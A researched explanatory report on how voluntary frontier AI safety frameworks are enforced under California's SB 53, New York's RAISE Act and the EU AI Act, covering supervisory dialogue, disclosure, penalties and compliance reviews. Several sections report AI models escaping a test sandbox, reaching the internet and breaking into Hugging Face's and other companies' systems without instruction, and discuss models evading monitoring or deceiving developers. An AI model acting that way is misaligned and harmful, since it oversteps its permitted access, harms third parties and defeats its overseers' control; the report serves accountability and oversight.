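# How voluntary safety frameworks for frontier AI are enforced: dialogue, disclosure and sanctions

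## What the frameworks are and how the law reaches them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets out which severe risks it tests for, which test results trigger action, and what safeguards follow. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023, when no law required them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their frameworks. New York will do the same from January 2027, and in the European Union companies can use a similar document to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Regulators therefore have to hold companies to documents that the companies wrote themselves and can still revise within limits.

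Voluntary safety frameworks can be enforced in three ways. Supervisory dialogue is a continuing, mostly confidential exchange in which a regulator questions a company and presses for changes without a formal penalty. Disclosure is the publication of information about a company's safety conduct by the company, a regulator or a third party. A sanction is a legal consequence that an authority imposes, such as a fine, an order to change conduct, repayment of profits or a restriction on a product.

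### What a framework contains

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks differ a good deal, but most have the same structure.

The company begins by naming its risk areas. The usual ones are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development. Some companies add models that copy themselves across servers, large-scale manipulation of people, or models that deceive their developers. For each area, the company describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company acted to reduce it. Evaluations,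 which are tests of what the model can do, show whether it is approaching the threshold.

When it is, the company has committed to two kinds of safeguards. Some limit what users can get from the model once it is available. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The rest of the document covers governance: who in the company makes decisions, whether outsiders check the work, and how often the company reviews the text.

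Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may not then release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have security controls in place during development. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards against the harm itself during development, whether or not it plans a release. A claim that OpenAI had broken the rule for "High" would depend on what counts as "meaningful" help and "sufficiently" minimized risk, and OpenAI is the first to judge both.

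METR's tallies also show which commitments are less common. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the document. Nine set capability thresholds (Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA do not). Nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to testing hard enough to bring out everything a model can do. Some of these documents, including Anthropic's, have changed since METR counted.

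### From company policy to statute

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of their own. Four more joined later. METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories still had none a year and a half after the summit. The commitments gave nobody the power to act against signatories that failed to publish. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frontier AI regimes by the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks the commitments among the two lightest and suggests that they are light because of negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

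California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, the firms that supply computing power and auditors, and required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown of a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which builds on what the leading companies were already doing. In the bill's findings, the legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks an industry practice, but says that not all of them report consistently or fully enough. CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, with the strictest proposals failing and the ones that mirrored industry practice becoming law. This probably explains a good part of why the statutes attach to documents that companies write themselves.

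### Three legal positions that share the word "voluntary"

People call almost all of these arrangements voluntary, and the word hides large differences in what happens when a company breaks its word.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary. A company that ignores them violates no frontier AI statute, though a false promise may still violate general law on misleading consumers or investors. Federal policy in the United States also relies largely on voluntary participation. According to CSIS, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests these models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and has a government testing body, the AI Security Institute.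 It has no frontier AI statute, so developers' safety commitments there are also voluntary.

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets companies write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow what they write. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mainly requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A frontier developer is large if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including those of its affiliates. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, but they must issue a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents.

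The framework must address ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. The statute leaves the substance to the developer. For example, a developer must describe its approach to thresholds but can decide where to set them. Once the description is public, failing to follow it is itself a violation, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 thus mainly regulates adherence (whether a company does what it wrote in its framework) and only slightly regulates adequacy (whether doing so would keep the risk acceptable).

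The company must review its framework once a year. It may also change the framework at any time without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. However, it may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, unless it makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The New York State Senate's print of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's duty to write, publish and comply with a framework almost word for word, except that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The two laws differ more in the institutions that administer them. California splits the work between an Attorney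 General who can sue and an Office of Emergency Services that mostly receives reports. New York creates a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, lets that office write rules, and makes large developers pay for it. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file there. New York's office looks much more like a standing supervisor, with the staff and the occasion for a continuing dialogue with developers.

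According to CSIS, Illinois's S.B. 315, which had won approval by June 2026, requires outside evaluation of frontier models, while California and New York only require developers to describe their use of it. How long any of the state laws will last is uncertain. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

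The word "voluntary" fits the EU arrangement least well. Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They can choose only how they demonstrate compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of the provision, they may rely on an approved code of practice or show "alternative adequate means". The Code that the Commission approved for this purpose dates from July 2025, and its safety chapter commits each signatory to a safety framework.

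Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* expressly states. Under Article 55, a provider gains a legal presumption of conformity only by following a harmonised European standard, and none exists yet. For now, signing mainly makes it easier for a company to present its case. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter and does not list Meta. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the European market, it has the same Article 55 duties as its competitors and must demonstrate compliance some other way.

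A framework under the Code also differs from a Californian one in what it requires and who can read it. The signatory has to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and justify its criteria for judging a risk acceptable. At least every twelve months after a model goes on the market, it must assess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate. It must give the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the text, and it publishes summaries where necessary. A Californian developer publishes the framework itself but may redact trade secrets and security details. Its only duties regarding the redacted passages are to explain the redactions and keep the original text for five years.

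The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission describes the year in between as a period of "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

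| Jurisdiction | Who supervises | What a large developer owes | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Model evaluation, mitigation of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity; signatories of the Code also commit to a framework | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models from 2027 |
| California | Attorney General brings cases; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A published framework and compliance with it, a report with each new model, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
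| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General brings cases | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on file with the office | 1 January 2027 |
| United States (federal) | No statutory supervisor; Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests by agreement | No statutory framework duty; access to models where the company has agreed to it | No statute |
| United Kingdom | No statutory supervisor; AI Security Institute tests by agreement | No statutory framework duty; the company's own pledges | No statute |

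### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and days later OpenAI attributed it to its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. According to *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well the models could hack. The models left the closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, though OpenAI had not told them to do any of this. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to the test.

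KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state, and that seems right for most of the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four branches require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED reads the last condition as exempting the test OpenAI was running. The wording is narrower than that, because it exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. KQED's account does not establish whether the models did deceive OpenAI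 in the statute's sense.

SB 53 required OpenAI not only to report but also to follow its own framework, including whatever it had written there about using its models internally and about models that evade oversight.

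## What counts as breaking a self-written framework

A developer can fail on a safety framework in four ways: by not publishing one, by not following it (a failure of adherence), by describing its own conduct falsely, or by following a framework that is too weak (a failure of adequacy). Proving each failure takes different evidence. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework on its website, but adherence depends on what happened inside the company, and adequacy depends on a technical judgement on which experts may disagree.

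### Which failures the law can reach

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) penalizes developers for lacking a safety framework, breaking their own framework or making false statements. The size of each penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

The statute's good-faith defence covers only statements, not the duty to follow the framework. So under the statute as written, a developer that honestly misreads its own framework is still in breach, though a court might well set a low penalty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill added this defence and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

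SB 53 does little to regulate whether safeguards are adequate, because developers set their own standards. Its ban on misleading statements might apply to a company that called its safeguards sufficient after its own staff had concluded otherwise. Even then, the penalty would be for the statement, and the company could leave the weak safeguards unchanged.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies whatever a provider's framework says, so the AI Office can object to a framework even if the provider has followed it perfectly. A signatory of the Code of Practice that departs from its own framework breaks a commitment under the Code, but it infringes the Act only if it also fails to meet Article 55.

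The Act has no direct equivalent of California's good-faith exception. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breached its duties or gave misleading information in response to a formal request. An honest mistake is therefore a defence only if the provider also took reasonable care.

| Failure | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
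|---|---|---|
| No framework | Penalty for large developers | Signatories owe the AI Office a framework; other providers must show compliance differently |
| Not following it | Penalty, with no good-faith exception | Weakens the provider's case; a fine requires an infringement of the Act |
| False description | Penalty, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable | Fine for misleading information in response to a formal request |
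| Framework too weak | Not covered, except through misleading statements | Covered by the duty to mitigate systemic risks |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes this treatment as a precaution. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber evaluations, so the company could not rule out that it had reached the High level.

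Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to have security controls, safeguards against misuse before an external release, and safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by hiding what it can do or sabotaging research. The table column that lists these safeguards attaches no further condition to them.

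The neighbouring column, which explains the risk, does contain a condition. It describes how the ability to get round OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, might let a model undermine the company's control over every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

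Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", explained its "intended meaning" and promised to make the wording more explicit in future versions.

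The Midas Project's reading seems stronger. The wording in the safeguards column is unconditional, and a separate table in the framework already deals with long-range autonomy. That table proposes a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has this ability and is High in any main risk area. If the cybersecurity row applied only to those models, it would add little. OpenAI can reply that the separate table lists only "potential" responses, that the safeguards column calls its contents "guidelines", and that a safeguard makes most sense where the risk it addresses exists. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary on the forum LessWrong, said that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that he saw no ambiguity.

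People disagreed much less about what OpenAI had done. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI therefore came close to admitting that it lacked safeguards the framework may have required.

Under OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI says it has no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The results in the system card are mixed. The model succeeded in 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, which the company took as a sign of better "long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage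 attack scenarios in a benchmark run by the security firm Irregular. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in late July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* and mentioned no official action over it, though an investigation could be under way without the public knowing.

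By then the Hugging Face break-in had weakened OpenAI's defence, at least for its newer models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and therefore required the safeguards even under OpenAI's own reading of its framework. The incident does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

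The break-in started a second argument about wording. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to qualify, but Johnston conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more serious exploit than the models had used, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

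### How vague wording defeats enforcement

In a lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General would have to prove that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53, that it required the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI did not have them. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, the Attorney General would also have to prove that the model had an ability that nobody can yet measure well. Each of these questions could take months of expert evidence, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so a prosecutor with a limited budget has good reason to choose a different case.

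The law also lets a company avoid the problem easily by amending its framework and publishing its reasons, which OpenAI could have done had it noticed the wording before the release. Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires a company only to choose a plan, describe it honestly and change it when necessary. The statute does not specify whether a new interpretation counts as a modification. If a new interpretation does not count, a company could narrow its duties by explaining what it had meant all along, without having to justify a change.

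It is also hard to tell which document is binding. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document states that it is the company's framework under SB 53, but does not say which document had that role in February. Its upper cyber tiers repeat the older definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, but it does not require OpenAI to halt development at the top tier or to apply misalignment safeguards to internal use when a model reaches High cyber capability. Instead, it commits the company to "appropriate" mitigations that reduce risk to "acceptable" levels. Since May, OpenAI has probably been able to break the Preparedness Framework without breaking the document that California can enforce.

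A case at xAI suggests that more precise wording does help. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but because the framework gave a number, an outsider could state the alleged breach in one sentence and xAI could dispute only whether the rule applied.

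Google's framework commits it to new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", a looser trigger that led to a longer exchange. In February 2026, its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. Gallagher's accounts of both complaints are written from the side of the Midas Project, which brought them. The Google complaint is harder to assess because the framework does not specify how large an increase is "material", or what Google must publish to show that it ran the tests.

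### What is known about adherence

These disputes came to light because somebody was looking for them, so they do not show how often companies keep their promises. A broader study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, covers an earlier set of promises, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The researchers scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and gave a company a point for an indicator if its public documents contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

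The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, scored zero. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and each scored at least 60 percent.

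These figures measure what companies disclosed by the end of 2024, which may differ a good deal from what they did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing proof. This matters most for weight security, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Some of the zeros also belong to companies that largely do not develop models. The figures could also be too high, because the study relied on the companies' own documents and could not verify their claims, so the 54 percent is neither a compliance rate nor a lower bound on one.

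The White House commitments included no way to monitor whether companies kept them, and Wang and colleagues found many of them too vague to score as written. For example, the researchers had to decide for themselves what evidence would show that a company "empowers" its safety teams. They recommend that future commitments include a specific goal and the evidence needed to prove that a company has met it. Following this advice would have prevented most of the argument between OpenAI and its critics about GPT-5.3-Codex.

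### Who could detect a breach

The Midas Project could make its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had publicly documented how it read the framework and where its monitoring was limited. SB 53 requires companies to publish some of this information. With each new model, a large developer must summarise the steps it took to follow its framework, which also gives the Attorney General a statement that may later prove false. But the developer writes this summary itself. It also sends summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain these through a records request.

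An outside reviewer with access to the company could see more. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent party check whether a company follows its framework, leaving aside whether the framework is good enough. When they wrote, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. The proposal runs from a light version to a much more thorough one:

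| Question | Lightest version | Fullest version |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with experts in the field |
| What can the reviewer see? | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Also internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
| How does the reviewer judge? | By the framework as written | By a detailed list of controls drawn from the framework |
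| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay to any action | Certain actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The choice in the third row would have mattered most for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the framework's table is ambiguous about when the misalignment safeguards applied. A reviewer who first turned the framework into a list of controls, rather than using it as written, would have had to ask OpenAI to resolve this, probably before the answer had consequences for a particular model.

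Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, mainly because research in other fields has found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Reviews would also assure boards, governments and competitors that a company was keeping its commitments. Assuring competitors matters because some companies judge acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released.

Reviews also have drawbacks. A reviewer may learn enough about a company's security to become a target for thieves, and the researchers cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews take staff time and money, which is harder on small companies, and employees may censor themselves in interviews. A careless review could create false confidence. Measures such as vetting reviewers and logging which files they open can reduce some of these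 risks. The lightest version of review avoids most of them but would also miss most breaches of the framework, because documents about how a company plans to govern itself do not show what it did.

Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation, but California's SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, a developer must report how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model, and it can comply by reporting that none did.

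Even a thorough compliance review does not fix a weak framework. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with the separate, thinner document it wrote to satisfy SB 53, because that document requires so little. She would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for company accounts in the United States. She reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescription a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers should not write them, so the two disagree mostly about whether companies should.

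Employees may know about a breach long before any reviewer does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe the Act was violated and report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Because failing to follow the framework violates the Act, a protected report can concern that failure alone, even if it poses no danger to the public. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

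These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Amendments removed contractors from the bill's protections, although an outside tester may be among the first to see that a company skipped a step. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and update them monthly on their reports.

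The European channels are more open to contractors but less open to the public. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an AI Office tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report a model provider anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another company's model can file a reasoned complaint about the model's provider, but not anonymously. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a group like the Midas Project could not use it to report that a company had ignored its own framework.

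## Supervisory dialogue

In supervisory dialogue, a regulator questions a developer over time, mostly in private, about whether it follows its own safety framework. Regulators usually begin by asking the company rather than waiting for information from a whistleblower or watchdog group.

A supervisory dialogue concerns how one company applies an existing rule, whereas in a consultation a public body asks companies and others what a rule should say before adopting it. In a negotiation, either side can walk away if it dislikes the terms. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU was relying on negotiated access to American models such as Anthropic's. No authority in Brussels could then have compelled Anthropic to agree. In a formal investigation, the law requires the company to answer and the authority can punish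 a false answer. A company in a supervisory dialogue can usually decline a question, though it knows that the regulator may ask again with legal force.

### The route through Articles 91 to 93

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so developers answer to a single regulator across the EU for these rules. Articles 91 to 93 give that regulator powers to question, test and correct a provider. Most of these powers formally belong to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office.

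| Step | When the AI Office can take it | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Before any of the next three steps, if it chooses | Articles 91 to 93 set no specific duty |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs documents or answers to assess compliance | Answer correctly and completely within the set period |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level | Give access to the model, including source code if asked |
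| Request for measures (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | Comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | When the provider offers safeguards during a structured dialogue | Keep the promise, which now has legal force |

The AI Office may open talks, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue", before it uses one of these powers. Of the three articles, only the European Commission's *Article 92* states the purpose of the talks, which is to learn about a model's internal testing, its safeguards, and the provider's other procedures for reducing systemic risk. None of the three sets a time limit for the talks or a consequence if they fail.

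When the European Commission requests information from a company under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, list the information required, set a deadline for the reply, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to issue a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

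The provisions on structured dialogue don't include the warning about fines that accompanies a formal request. An official who suspects that a company's informal answer is incomplete therefore has a good reason to repeat the question in a formal request, and the company may prefer to keep the conversation informal for the same reason.

If a company's answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 also lets it evaluate a model without first requesting information when it is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls access to the model the most significant part of this power, which seems right, because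 access lets the AI Office test a company's claims. Article 92 leaves the details of evaluations to further Commission rules, and in the European Commission's *Call for participants* the AI Office invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It does not mention Article 55, which sets out the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can request mitigation of those risks only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". On a plain reading, the AI Office must therefore evaluate a model before it can formally ask for stronger safeguards. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before the Office asks a provider to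 restrict or withdraw a model, but that is a far heavier demand.

Binding commitments offer a way round this. If the provider of a model with systemic risk proposes safeguards during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Article 93 does not require an evaluation for this either, so the Commission can close the matter for the provider and obtain an enforceable duty much sooner than if it tested the model first. But it may do so on the provider's terms, since the provider drafts the offer and knows better than the officials how much difference the safeguards will make.

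### The year without powers

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office had few supervisory tools other than dialogue. EUbusiness reported that the Office planned to work closely with providers during that year, particularly signatories of the Code of Practice. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

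The European Commission calls the AI Office's technical compliance dialogues of that year "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. It said before August that the AI Office would continue and perhaps intensify them once it had its formal powers. The AI Office may use those powers where the dialogues "are not sufficient".

Accounts of how well the dialogues worked differ between the companies' side and the regulator's. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the supervisory approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In March 2026 a Commission official was less satisfied, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. The official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had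 hesitated to share information, including in the summary of training data that the Act requires. This is a single remark without numbers, but because the summary was already a legal duty, it is some evidence against the idea that companies hold back mainly out of fear of publicity, or that goodwill will persuade them to share more.

Dialogue seems to have worked better in the summer's incidents, giving the Commission early warning. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their models' break-ins before the news became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The officials were in contact with both developers, expected more information from them, and left open whether they would follow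 up formally. The companies may have acted as much from legal duty as from trust in the regulator, though, because the Act already required reports of serious incidents and enforcement was to begin two days later.

### The first requests and what followed

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in the week of Monday, 24 August 2026, according to its own statements. Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by 26 August a Commission spokesman had confirmed that requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. This rules out Mondaq's date of 29 August, which may come from a LinkedIn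 post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend. Mätzler's date of 24 August is probably right.

The AI Office asked about two different subjects. Some of the developers of the most advanced models received questions on security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists what the Commission wanted to know:

- whether the developer had adequate cybersecurity and physical protection for its models;
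- how it would stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model;
- what access it gave to external evaluators, and what it did about their recommendations;
- how it monitored the use of a model after release.

According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen later added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A safety framework has to address several of these points, so the answers should let the AI Office compare a company's framework with its practice.

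The other requests concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, they went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or taken part in the informal compliance dialogues. Some of these companies may have had only older models, which have until 2027 to comply.

Nemko Digital reports that, according to Virkkunen, the security requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This gives companies a reason to talk, since those that do may avoid a formal request backed by the threat of a fine. It also means that the AI Office may hold only informal answers from the developers it knows best. If one of those answers proves false, the specific penalty for misleading replies to a formal request will not apply.

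The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to "supply the information requested", whatever the letter's title. Under the Act's separate rules for certain AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined if it gives a misleading answer, according to Mondaq.

In October the AI Office sent the two companies formal requests about the break-ins after judging the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays but has not verified. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, also dates questions about the incidents to October.

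Virkkunen confirmed a round of questions on Friday, 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that she told journalists in Lisbon that the largest companies had by then answered the August requests and the AI Office was studying their replies. The new questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic and covered how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that newer models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether the October and November reports describe two separate rounds or partly the same one.

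The Commission's requests are a preliminary step before it decides whether to open an investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Journalists have already called these exchanges an investigation. In December, however, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies, although Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings soon.

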